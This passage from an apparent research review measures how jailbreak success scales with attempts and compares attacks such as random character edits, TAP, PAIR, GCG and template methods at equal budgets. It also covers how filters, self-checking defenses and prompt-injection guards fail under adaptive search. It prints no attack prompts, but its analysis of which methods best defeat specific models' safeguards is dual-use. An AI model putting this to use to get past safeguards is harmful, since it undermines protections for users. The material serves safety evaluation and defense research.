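| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.28 | 0.27 | 78.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.29 | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.24 | 50.8% | 49.7% |

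The line fits well over this range, but this check is easier than a real forecast. Hughes and colleagues estimated the rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts by resampling all 10,000, so those rates already reflect later attempts. When they used only the first 1,000 attempts, their text forecasts for 10,000 were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. For forecasts at 7,200 attempts, the average error was 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio.

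The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. One reason is that the resampling gave a hit rate of zero to every request that hadn't yet succeeded. The researchers tried giving these requests small hit rates instead, somewhat below the lowest they had observed. This reduced the error from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With images, however, the corrected forecasts were 32 points too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 too high for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

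When b is small, the last requests take a very large number of attempts to break. If the line for Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued beyond the data, a 90% success rate would take about 230,000 attempts per request, and 99% would take more than a billion.

### Where the power law comes from

The straight line is puzzling at first, since each request's chance of surviving falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced it to the requests with the lowest hit rates. The argument is roughly as follows:

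1. After N attempts, requests with hit rates far above 1/N have almost certainly broken, and those with hit rates far below 1/N almost certainly haven't.
2. The unbroken share is therefore close to the share of requests with hit rates below about 1/N.
3. If the share of requests with hit rates below x is proportional to xᵇ when x is small, the unbroken share is proportional to N^(−b).

A power law provably appears when the density of hit rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then. For a Beta distribution, b equals α. The results from the Best-of-N experiments fit this explanation. Individual requests broke exponentially fast on every model, while the average followed a power law on most of them. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request broke within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

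The exponent therefore depends on the list of requests as much as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty. A different mix of requests could produce another exponent, or no power law.

Even when a power law exists, it may not be visible in the first attempts. Kazdan and colleagues describe a case where the unbroken share is the sum of two power laws, one large but shrinking fast and the other small but shrinking slowly. For example, suppose the unbroken share is 0.95/N + 0.05/N^0.1 after N attempts. On a log-log plot, a straight line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.24% of requests will be unbroken after 1,000 attempts. The actual share is 2.6%, more than ten times the prediction. They also point out that an ordinary straight-line fit treats the points on the curve as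 independent and equally precise, although the points come from the same attempts and differ in precision.

### Forecasts from a hundred attempts

Instead of fitting the curve, an evaluator can estimate the distribution of hit rates and calculate the curve from it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method called SABER. They assume that hit rates follow a Beta distribution, so that for large N

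1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β. The evaluator makes n attempts on each request, estimates α from the number of successes on each, and extends the measured success rate:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

A larger α means that the success rate grows faster, although one passage of the paper states the reverse.

They tested SABER on the same 159 requests as Hughes and colleagues, with three attacks, two targets and two judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to find the true success rates. When SABER used 100 attempts to forecast the success rate at 1,000, it was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes the observed share of successes as each request's hit rate, was off by 12.04 points.

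Five of the combinations had success rates above 98% after 1,000 attempts, which makes the average error look small. For random text edits alone, the average error was 2.8 points for SABER and 19 for the simpler method. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in only nine of the twelve cases, though the forecasts were fairly accurate in the other three.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given success rate. Based on 200 attempts per request, it predicted that random edits would need 466 attempts to break 95% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, and the true number was 484.

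ADV-LLM is a language model that learned to write adversarial suffixes by attacking Llama 3 8B. Against GPT-4.1 mini, it succeeded more often than random edits on the first attempt, but random edits had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, random edits had broken 93% of requests and ADV-LLM 75%. The estimates of α were 0.37 for random edits and 0.16 for ADV-LLM. At these values, making ten times as many attempts breaks 57% of the remaining requests with random edits, but only 31% with ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM was trained beforehand and doesn't use GPT-4.1 mini's answers, so this result doesn't show whether random edits would also overtake an attack that was still learning.

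Kazdan and colleagues also use a Beta distribution, but they choose which request to try next based on the results so far. In simulations with a few very hard requests among many easy ones, concentrating attempts on the hardest requests gave much better forecasts. The hardest requests determine how the curve behaves at large N, whereas an easy request affects it about the same whether its hit rate is 25% or 75%.

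### New edits and repeated answers

Biroli, whose measurements of hit rates appeared in the cost calculations, denies that the success rate follows a clean power law. In this account, a harmful answer has to get past two barriers. One, A, is the same for every version of a request. The other, E, depends on the edit and varies at random. The probability that one answer to an edited request is harmful is

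p = e^(−A − E/T),

with a maximum of 1, where T is the temperature. Five numbers describe a model under a given kind of edit: the average and spread of A across requests, the average and spread of a parameter that sets the typical size of E, and the correlation between the two.

The separate barriers make it possible to distinguish new edits from repeated answers to the same edit. If an attacker makes N edits and samples M answers to each, the probability that a request survives is

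[average over edits of (1 − p)ᴹ]ᴺ.

Suppose one edit in ten works half of the time and the others never work. An attacker who tries ten edits and gets one answer from each succeeds about 40% of the time. Getting ten answers from a single edit succeeds only about 10% of the time, because nine times out of ten that edit can't work. For the same number of answers, trying new edits is always at least as good as repeating one.

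Sampling several answers to the same prompt can still save computation, since the target processes the prompt only once. Biroli calculates that if processing a new prompt takes as much computation as writing an answer, the most efficient attack on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct samples about four answers per edit. If processing takes a tenth as much, the best number falls to about 1.3. In the earlier GCG example, processing a new prompt took about 9% as much computation as writing and judging an answer, so one answer per edit is probably close to best for an evaluator who judges every answer.

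### A power law that keeps getting steeper

The bell curve that Biroli fitted to the logarithms of the hit rates implies fewer extremely low hit rates than any power law, so the exponent b keeps rising slowly as N grows. A straight line fitted to the early attempts therefore underestimates later success, the opposite of the error in Kazdan and colleagues' example.

To test this on two small Qwen models with 400 AdvBench requests, Biroli estimated the five numbers from 100 edits with 300 answers each, and compared the forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 edits with one answer each. The barrier model's forecasts of the unbroken share were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models. Forecasts from a Beta distribution estimated from the same 100 edits were wrong by factors of about 1.6 and 1.9.

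| Method | Test data | Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Hughes and colleagues) | Random text edits, 159 requests, mostly commercial models | From 1,000 attempts to 10,000 | 4.4 percentage points |
| SABER (Feng and colleagues) | Three attacks, 159 requests, two models | From 100 attempts to 1,000 | 1.66 percentage points |
| Barrier model (Biroli) | Random noise, 400 requests, two small open models | From 100 edits with 300 answers each to 10,000 edits with one answer each | A factor of 1.2 in the unbroken share |

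These errors can't be used to rank the methods, because they were measured on different data, over different ranges and in different units. For instance, if 1% of requests are unbroken, an error of a factor of 1.2 is only 0.2 percentage points. The barrier model's forecasts also used 30,000 answers per request, compared with 1,000 for the straight line and 100 for SABER. The direct comparison between the barrier model and the Beta distribution is more informative, but it has two weaknesses.

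One limitation is the main judge's accuracy. When Biroli checked a sample of answers by hand, only 14% of those the judge had flagged on the smaller model were harmful. Almost all of its flags were false among the 20 hardest requests, which matter most for the shape of the curve. The barrier model still forecast better than the Beta distribution under stricter labels. With a second judge, or with both judges required to agree, its forecasts were off by a factor of less than 1.1, compared with 1.25 to 1.7 for the Beta distribution.

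The other weakness is that the long runs edited the input by adding random noise to its numerical form, which an attacker can do only with access to the model's internals. Biroli also tried the character edits used in Best-of-N, and the barrier model matched the results to within 1.7 percentage points on average. But that test stopped at 100 edits per request, too few for the two distributions to differ much.

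### Requests that no attempt has broken

All three methods imply that every request will eventually break, because none of them allows a hit rate of exactly zero. Hughes and colleagues suggest from their trend that Best-of-N may eventually break any request. But this conclusion comes from the curve they chose, and the data can't confirm it, because a request that survives 10,000 attempts may have a hit rate of one in a million or of zero.

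The simpler method that Feng and colleagues tested assumes that a request with no successes so far will never break. Its large errors show that this assumption is usually wrong after 100 attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, it predicted that random edits would break 77% of requests within 1,000 attempts, but they broke 93%. Biroli assumes only that an unbroken request has a low hit rate, and estimates how low from the other requests. With labels that required both judges to agree, 39 of the 400 requests on one Qwen model and 43 on the other were still unbroken after 10,000 edits.

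Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests has a hit rate of zero. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π.

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) consider the reverse case, in which even the safest request has some minimum hit rate. They show that the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is proportional to N^(−ν) × e^(−μN), where μ is zero if some requests are almost perfectly safe and positive if none are. On small Llama models, this share fell roughly as a power law without an attack, and much faster, at an exponential rate, after they added suffixes from GCG or AutoDAN.

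An evaluator could distinguish these accounts by measuring how the exponent of the unbroken share changes at large N. If 20% of requests remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts and 10% after 10,000, the exponent over that range is log₁₀(20/10), or about 0.3.

| Hit rates of the hardest requests | Exponent as attempts increase |
|---|---|
| Some are exactly zero | Falls towards zero |
| They follow a Beta distribution | Levels off at α |
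| Their logarithms follow a bell curve | Keeps rising slowly |
| None is below some minimum | Rises in proportion to N |

On the larger Qwen model, Biroli measured exponents of 0.33 at 30 edits, 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000, with no sign of levelling off. The exponent also rises on five of the six models in the table above in the text results of Hughes and colleagues. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, the exponent of the unbroken share was 0.10 between 100 and 1,000 attempts and 0.15 between 1,000 and 10,000. A rising exponent is weaker evidence against a Beta distribution than it seems, because a Beta distribution in which most hit rates are tiny also produces one until N is very large.

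A short list of requests can falsely suggest a minimum hit rate. Every finite list has a hardest request, and once that is the only one likely to remain unbroken, the share of unbroken requests falls exponentially with further attempts. Biroli tested for this by repeating the analysis on random subsets of the requests. The exponential fall began later in larger subsets, whereas a true minimum would make it begin at about the same point regardless of subset size. The test used random noise without optimized suffixes, so it doesn't rule out a true minimum in the attacks that Halder and colleagues studied.

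False positives can have the same effect, because with enough attempts the judge will eventually flag a failure even on a request that the model always handles safely. Settling the question for character edits would therefore take thousands of requests, at least 10,000 attempts on each, and a judge whose false-positive rate is well below the lowest hit rate the evaluator wants to measure.

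## Attacks on language models compared at equal budgets

Because success curves can cross, a fair test gives every attack the same budget and records how many requests it has broken at each point up to that limit. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, but they measured the budget in different units, and in some cases which attack did best depended on the unit.

### Eleven attacks with up to 100 calls

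In the experiments by He and colleagues, each attack could make up to 100 calls to the target model for each of HarmBench's 200 standard requests, and it stopped at its first success. Every answer from the target counted as one call, including refusals and answers during an attack's warm-up. The targets ran at temperature 0, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, judged their answers. Attacks that needed a second language model used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

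Random edits (Best-of-N) succeeded on an average of 81.3% of requests, more than any of the six guided attacks but less than ReNeLLM, CodeAttack and CipherChat.

The averages hide large differences between targets.

| Target | Random edits | Best guided attack | Guided attacks ahead of random edits | Best set of templates | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | Rainbow Teaming, 96.0% | 0 of 6 | CodeAttack, 95.5% | 99.0% |
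| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | Rainbow Teaming, 98.0% | 2 of 6 | CodeAttack, 96.0% | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.0% | Rainbow Teaming, 72.5% | 0 of 6 | CipherChat, 92.0% | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.0% | PAIR, 30.5% | 0 of 6 | CodeAttack, 83.5% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | TAP, 85.0% | 4 of 6 | CipherChat, 96.0% | 98.5% |

Random edits beat TAP overall only because of the two gpt-oss models, where they averaged 82% and TAP averaged 40%. On the other three targets, TAP averaged 90% and random edits 81%. He and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models refuse in highly uniform language, which gives TAP little information for choosing its next strategy. Uniform refusals don't affect random edits, which are made without using the model's previous answers.

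The lead over Rainbow Teaming is also fragile. Rainbow Teaming broke no requests on gpt-oss-120b in this comparison, although it broke 47% of JailbreakBench's requests on the same model. Without gpt-oss-120b, random edits would lead by only 1.5 points.

### How the order changes with the budget

On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had broken 60.5% of HarmBench requests after five calls, while random edits had broken 43.5%. After 100 calls, random edits had broken 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. The averages over all five targets on JailbreakBench follow the same pattern.

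| Calls per request | Random edits | TAP | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 16.4% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 40.4% |
| 5 | 27.2% | 36.4% | 29.8% | 24.4% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 38.4% | 45.2% | 36.8% | 33.4% | 92.4% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% | 55.0% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 78.6% | 71.6% | 54.4% | 77.2% | 99.4% |

TAP did better than random edits with ten calls per request, but worse with 100. Good templates do even better on a small budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single CodeAttack template broke 62% of requests on the first call, and neither PAIR nor random edits reached that rate within ten calls.

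Small gaps in these tables mean little. Random edits don't use an attacker model, yet their HarmBench average was 81.3% in one set of results and 78.4% in another, and on gpt-oss-20b the two sets differed by 6.5 points. The 1.4-point gap between random edits and Rainbow Teaming on JailbreakBench is smaller than either of these differences.

### Stronger attackers and newer targets

A weak attacker model could make guided attacks look worse than they are, so He et al. repeated the tests with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the attacker. AutoDAN's HarmBench average rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, while the other attacks changed by at most 5.1 points. Random edits still beat all six guided attacks on average. But both attacker models have about seven billion parameters, so these tests don't show how the attacks would perform with a much stronger model.

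Newer targets change the result even with the weak attacker. The 20-call test described earlier used JailbreakBench's 100 requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Target | Random edits | TAP | ReNeLLM | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 33% | 60% | 96% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36% | 31% | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 50% | 31% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% | 12% | 54% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 43% | 21% | 11% |

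On the three commercial models, TAP succeeded on five times as many requests as random edits did. The small budget explains only part of this gap, because after ten calls TAP's success rate was 4.7 times that of random edits on these models but only 1.2 times on the five older targets. TAP also beat ReNeLLM on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so even well-designed undirected attacks no longer do best on every model.

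TAP made about 47 attacker calls per request on the commercial models. Even if each one counted as a call to the target, the total would be at most 67 calls. Random edits broke 4.3% of requests after ten calls and 7.0% after 20, a gain of 0.27 percentage points per call. Even if that rate held through 67 calls, random edits would break only about 20% of requests, compared with TAP's 35%.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an expanded version of the red-team study of Claude models described earlier, reports that TAP succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 requests against Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Claude Fable 5. The study's six fixed disguises, tried once each, together succeeded on at most 1.0% and 0.2%. TAP had a larger budget of up to 36 prompts per run, but at the same hit rate, 36 disguised prompts per request would succeed on no more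 than 6.1% and 1.3%.

Feedback explains only part of TAP's advantage. About half of TAP's successes on Claude Fable 5 came in the first round, before the attacker model had received any answer from the target. The study also tested Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP), in which an attacker model uses a persuasion technique to rewrite a request once, without feedback.

| Target | PAP, one rewrite without feedback | TAP |
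|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.6% | 8.8% |

The undirected rewrite came close to TAP on Claude Fable 5.1 with a small fraction of the calls, but it almost never worked on Claude Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model against Claude Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference.

### What a different judge would change

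On Claude Opus 4.8, the scorer that PAIR and TAP used during the attack flagged successes in about 49% of PAIR runs and 16% of TAP runs. Franco's panel of five judges then reviewed them, and the rates fell to 7.7% for PAIR and 8.5% for TAP. By the first scorer alone, PAIR would have looked three times as effective as TAP. PAIR ran on fewer kinds of request, but that can't explain such a large change.

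The choice of judge may also explain some of the lead that random edits had over TAP on the gpt-oss models. When He and colleagues ran CodeAttack's eight templates on these models in both JailbreakBench tests, Llama Guard 4 counted 89% and 82% of requests as broken, while GPT-4o counted 86% and 76%. TAP, however, scored 56% and 31% with 100 calls and Llama Guard 4, and 60% and 31% with only 20 calls and GPT-4o. More calls can't lower a success rate, so Llama Guard 4 was probably stricter than GPT-4o on TAP's answers, although variation between runs could also explain a gap this small.

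### Counting operations instead of calls

He and colleagues tested no gradient attacks, which need the target's weights. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG, PAIR and a random choice among eight templates, and measured the budget in arithmetic operations. They gave each attack up to ten steps on each HarmBench request and repeated every run with ten random seeds. Their main measure is the average number of operations used per request by the time an attack has broken half of the requests.

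Because people wrote these templates, the results show how effective known templates are without feedback, not how effective random edits are. Ten draws from eight templates include about six different ones on average.

| Target | GCG, trillion operations to break half | PAIR | Random templates | Higher success after ten steps, PAIR or templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 | Equal, at 99% |
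| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 | PAIR, 97% to 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31 | 21 | PAIR, 98% to 86% |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 | Templates, 83% to 75% |
| Tulu 3 8B, before its final training stage | 521 | 80 | 41 | PAIR, 75% to 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 | Templates, 90% to 79% |

Random templates needed the fewest operations on every target. On three targets, PAIR had a higher success rate than the templates after ten steps, so an evaluator who counted steps instead of operations would have preferred PAIR. Where GCG reached a 50% success rate, it needed between 2 and 20 times as many operations as the templates. But ten steps cover only the beginning of a normal GCG run, so a full run might achieve much higher success rates.

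The published totals don't match the paper's formula. Under that formula, each verdict from the judge should take the roughly 32 trillion operations calculated earlier, but the total for templates on the smallest target is only 8 trillion. Counting the judge's computation in full would add the same amount to every step of every attack. That would narrow the templates' lead, and could reverse it on a target such as Qwen3 4B if PAIR needs fewer steps there to succeed on half of the requests.

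From Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B, the number of operations needed to break half of the requests rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models resist gradient attacks better, but most of the 20-fold rise comes from each step needing more operations. The 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters, and nearly all of GCG's work is running the target, so each step takes about 15 times as many operations. The remaining factor is only about 1.3. GCG's success after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, so the larger model was harder to break, but by much less than a factor of 20.

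*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also compares four kinds of attack, including sampling-based selection, by the number of operations they use. Attacks that rewrite the prompt tended to be more efficient than those that optimize it, which agrees with PAIR's lead over GCG in the table.

### Learning which template to use

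Instead of choosing jailbreak templates at random, an attacker can learn which ones work on the target. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 15 open models, using 70 known jailbreaks. The learning attack uses bandit algorithms, which favor the options that have worked best so far. With one attempt per request, two of these algorithms beat uniformly random choice by about 27 and 37 percentage points. On gpt-oss-20b, learning succeeded on 49% of requests, while one of the jailbreaks that worked best on other models succeeded on only 6%.

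The comparison doesn't count the calls used for training. The algorithms first trained on 9,036 requests, with one call for each, and were then tested on 1,239 requests. Spread over the test requests, the training adds about seven calls to each one. On an equal budget, the random method would have had about eight attempts per request instead of one, but Shukla and colleagues didn't test that. When they removed the training phase and let the algorithms learn during the test, success rates fell sharply for the algorithms that receive only one result per request.

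Whether practice is worthwhile depends on how many requests can reuse its results, as they can with a GCG suffix. An attacker can also practice on a different model from the target. Choices learned on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 worked on 87% of requests against the 27-billion version, two percentage points below choices learned on the larger model itself.

### Five hundred iterations of three different things

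Attacks given the same number of iterations can still have different budgets. In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers (2026) gave three guided attacks 500 iterations each on 18 HarmBench requests, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and Llama Guard 3 as the final judge. AttnGCG is a version of GCG that also makes the target pay more attention to the suffix. PAPILLON is a fuzzer like GPTFuzzer, but it starts without templates and writes new ones for each request.

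| | GPTFuzzer | PAPILLON | AttnGCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 500 iterations meant | 500 templates, each tried on all 18 requests | Up to 500 calls per request, stopping at a success | 500 gradient steps per request |
| Calls to the target | 9,000 | 6,600 | not counted |
| Requests broken | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Time per request broken | 13 minutes | 87 minutes | 6.4 hours |
| Fees for outside models, per request broken | $0.03 | $0.68 | none |

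Martignago and colleagues warn that with 18 requests, one more success or failure could change the ranking. The warning is fair for PAPILLON and AttnGCG, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as GPTFuzzer's lead over PAPILLON less than once in a thousand times. Unequal judging is a bigger concern. For each request, the final judge could check all of GPTFuzzer's apparent successes until it confirmed one, but it checked only PAPILLON's best attempt and the answer to AttnGCG's final suffix. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG does much better when an evaluator samples many answers.

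GPTFuzzer began with 25 human-written templates, which the researchers think may already have worked on the target. They didn't test the templates unchanged, so the result doesn't show that the fuzzer's feedback helped. They didn't test random edits either, but He and colleagues tested both attacks on the same model. Within 100 calls, random edits succeeded on 96.0% of requests and GPTFuzzer on 78.5%.

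### Calls or operations

He and colleagues prefer to count calls rather than operations because every attack has to call the target, anyone can count the calls, and providers limit them. Nobody outside the company knows how many operations a closed model uses. Attacks that use the same number of operations can also make very different numbers of calls, and so carry different risks of losing an account. They acknowledge that counting calls doesn't account for prompt length or the provider's prices.

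Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to count operations because the total includes the work of the target, the attacker model, the judge and any gradient calculations. The count doesn't depend on the hardware, and an evaluator can convert it into energy or money. Counting only calls to the target can leave out much of this work. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, ReNeLLM broke 60% of JailbreakBench requests with one call to the target but about 17 to the attacker model, while PAIR needed up to 13 calls to the target and about seven to the attacker model.

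Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, side with calls, because each one gives the system's defenders a chance to notice the attack. They give a successful attack the score

1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²,

where K is the number of steps after the first and N the maximum allowed, and a failed attack scores zero. The formula doesn't serve its purpose well. GCG loses points for steps that an attacker would run on a private copy of the model, where no defender is watching. The penalty also depends on each attack's own maximum, so the last of PAIR's 20 steps costs as much as the last of GCG's 250.

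Their unadjusted results are more useful. On three older models, PAIR with 20 steps succeeded on 17%, 31% and 60% of requests. PAP, with a single rewrite and no feedback, succeeded on 16%, 25% and 61%. By Menon and Cheng's own reasoning, PAIR gave defenders up to 20 times as many chances to notice the attack, with almost no gain in success rate.

The right budget unit depends on whom the evaluator is trying to imitate. A developer can't be banned from its own model, so its limit is computation or money. An outside attacker on a commercial service may run out of calls first. Where random edits already lead at equal calls, measuring by computation widens their lead, because they use no attacker model. The choice of unit matters most where a guided attack needs fewer calls but more computation.

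Budgets are harder to compare in either unit when an attack takes several turns. Zhang and colleagues point out in *MT-JailBench* that such an attack may succeed more often simply because its turns, retries and strategies add up to a larger search. The study by He and colleagues left out multi-turn attacks.

The table brings together the comparisons between attacks with and without feedback, along with the contest among three guided attacks.

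| Target | Budget | Ahead | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 calls | TAP | Random edits |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 calls | Random edits | TAP |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 100 calls | Random edits | All six guided attacks |
| GPT-4o | 100 calls | TAP, PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo, Rainbow Teaming | Random edits |
| GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 calls | TAP | Random edits |
| Qwen3 4B | 10 steps | PAIR | Random templates |
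| Qwen3 4B | Operations to break half of the requests | Random templates | PAIR, GCG |
| 15 open models | 1 call, practice not counted | Learned choice of template | Random choice of template |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 iterations, defined differently for each attack | GPTFuzzer | PAPILLON, AttnGCG |

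## Targets protected by filters and usage limits

Most of the targets in those comparisons were models on their own. Commercial services usually add filters, and they may slow down or close accounts that keep triggering the filters. Filters change the hit rates in the inequality, and account limits change the costs.

### How protection changes both sides

Let s be the share of successful random attempts that would still succeed after a developer adds a filter, and t the same share for a guided attack. The hit rates fall to s × p and t × q, so random attempts find more failures for the same cost when

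(t × q) / (s × p) < c.

A filter can change which attack finds more failures per dollar only if it blocks a larger share of one attack's successful prompts than of the other's. Suppose random attempts succeed 5% of the time, and guided attempts succeed 20% of the time but cost ten times as much. Without a filter, random attempts find 2.5 times as many failures per dollar. If a filter lets through one in 1,000 of the random successes and one in ten of the guided ones, the guided attack finds 40 times as many per dollar.

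Account bans add a cost that both attacks share. If ℓ is the average cost of lost accounts per attempt, the earlier formula for c becomes

c = 1 + g / (a + j + ℓ).

Suppose producing and judging an answer costs 1 cent and guidance adds 9 cents, so that c is 10 without bans. If the provider blocks nearly every prompt and closes an account after 50 blocked prompts, and a new account costs $10, then ℓ is 20 cents per prompt and c falls to about 1.4. A guided attack then breaks even with a hit rate only 43% higher than that of a random attack. If a new account costs 10 cents, c is still 8.5, so bans make a large difference only when accounts are expensive to replace.

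This calculation assumes that the provider blocks both attacks equally often and sees all of their attempts. The provider can't see the attempts an attacker makes while searching on a private copy of an open model.

### Random edits against two kinds of filter

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much filters reduce the success of random character edits, again with 100 attempts on each of 100 requests. The table shows the results for SAGE, the self-checking defense described earlier, and includes their fixed template for comparison.

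| Target | Random edits, no defense | Random edits, SAGE | Template used once, SAGE | Template used 100 times, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 3% | 4.7% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 0% | 1.8% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 0% | 0.2% | 15% |

On Qwen, single random edits succeeded 17% of the time without a defense, but none of 10,000 succeeded against SAGE. The template's success rate fell from 50% to 1.8%. SAGE therefore made the ratio between the two attacks' success rates, which had been about three to one, much larger. A plausible reason is that a scrambled request is still readable, so a model that has to assess it first can recognize its meaning. Neither attack uses feedback, so this result favors better-designed prompts over surface edits but doesn't measure the effect of guidance.

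Zhang and colleagues varied the type of prompt and the amount of random variation independently on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that SAGE and a separate classifier had different weaknesses. Changing the type of prompt raised the number of broken requests from 7 to 67 against SAGE, while adding variation to the same type of prompt raised it from 13 to 57 against the classifier.

The classifier always returns the same verdict for the same prompt, so repeating a blocked prompt is useless, but each new version is another chance to find a mistake. The researchers tried to remove this advantage by standardizing capitalization, spacing and special characters before the check, but every edited version of a request remained distinct.

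SAGE's verdict is part of the target's own sampled output, so even an unchanged prompt gets a new verdict each time. Random edits are therefore a poor test of a model that checks requests itself, though they are a reasonable test of a classifier. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate check with no randomness, but they didn't measure how much it would slow the service or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

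### Rare failures and repeated attempts

On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts, but at least one attempt got through for 12 of 100 requests. Those 12 requests averaged only one or two unsafe answers each, compared with about 44 for each of the 10 requests where attempts got past the classifier.

If the failures were spread evenly over the broken requests, a test with ten attempts per request would have found about two of SAGE's 12 broken requests and nearly all of the classifier's 10. The evaluator would have concluded that SAGE was much safer, although an attacker with 100 attempts could break slightly more requests with SAGE than with the classifier. Evaluators therefore need to report the share of requests broken within the number of attempts a real attacker could make, as well as the average rate per attempt.

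### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

More attempts help only if the attack can produce prompts that work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some defenses added instructions to the prompt, while others retrained the model, used filters, or relied on a check that was meant to be secret from the attacker.

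The researchers chose an attack for each defense and adapted it where necessary. In one attack, a model made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per case and was then trained to favor what had scored well. In another, a language model rewrote earlier prompts based on their results, for up to 800 queries. Success rates exceeded 90% against most defenses. Circuit breakers, which random edits had defeated on 52% of requests in the original Best-of-N study, failed on 100%. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model retrained to ignore planted instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

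Many of these tests involved prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or calendar entry. The table compares a standard fixed prompt from the AgentDojo benchmark with the 800-query search.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed prompt | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
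| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Against GPT-5 Mini, the fixed prompt never worked, even without a defense, so it couldn't show whether any defense helped. The search succeeded in 75% of the undefended cases and in about half or more of the defended ones.

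This is the strongest evidence that a failed static test reveals little about a determined attacker. It is less direct evidence about random testing, because the search had up to 800 queries and the fixed prompt had no comparable series of attempts. Nasr and colleagues didn't give random edits the same number of queries, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of trying more prompts.

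They also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge was beaten by at least one person, although for some the success rate per submission rounds to 0.0%. The automated search also attempted 29 of the scenarios. It succeeded on 69% of them, while the participants collectively succeeded on all 29. This comparison favors the participants, because many of them tried each scenario while the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

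Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how many resources an attack required and asked only whether a defense could be broken. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should instead aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers can spend. That goal is sensible for a company that can't stop every attack, but most of these defenses didn't achieve it either. On Gemini, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, which required the most queries of the seven defenses. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

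### Expert effort against deployed safeguards

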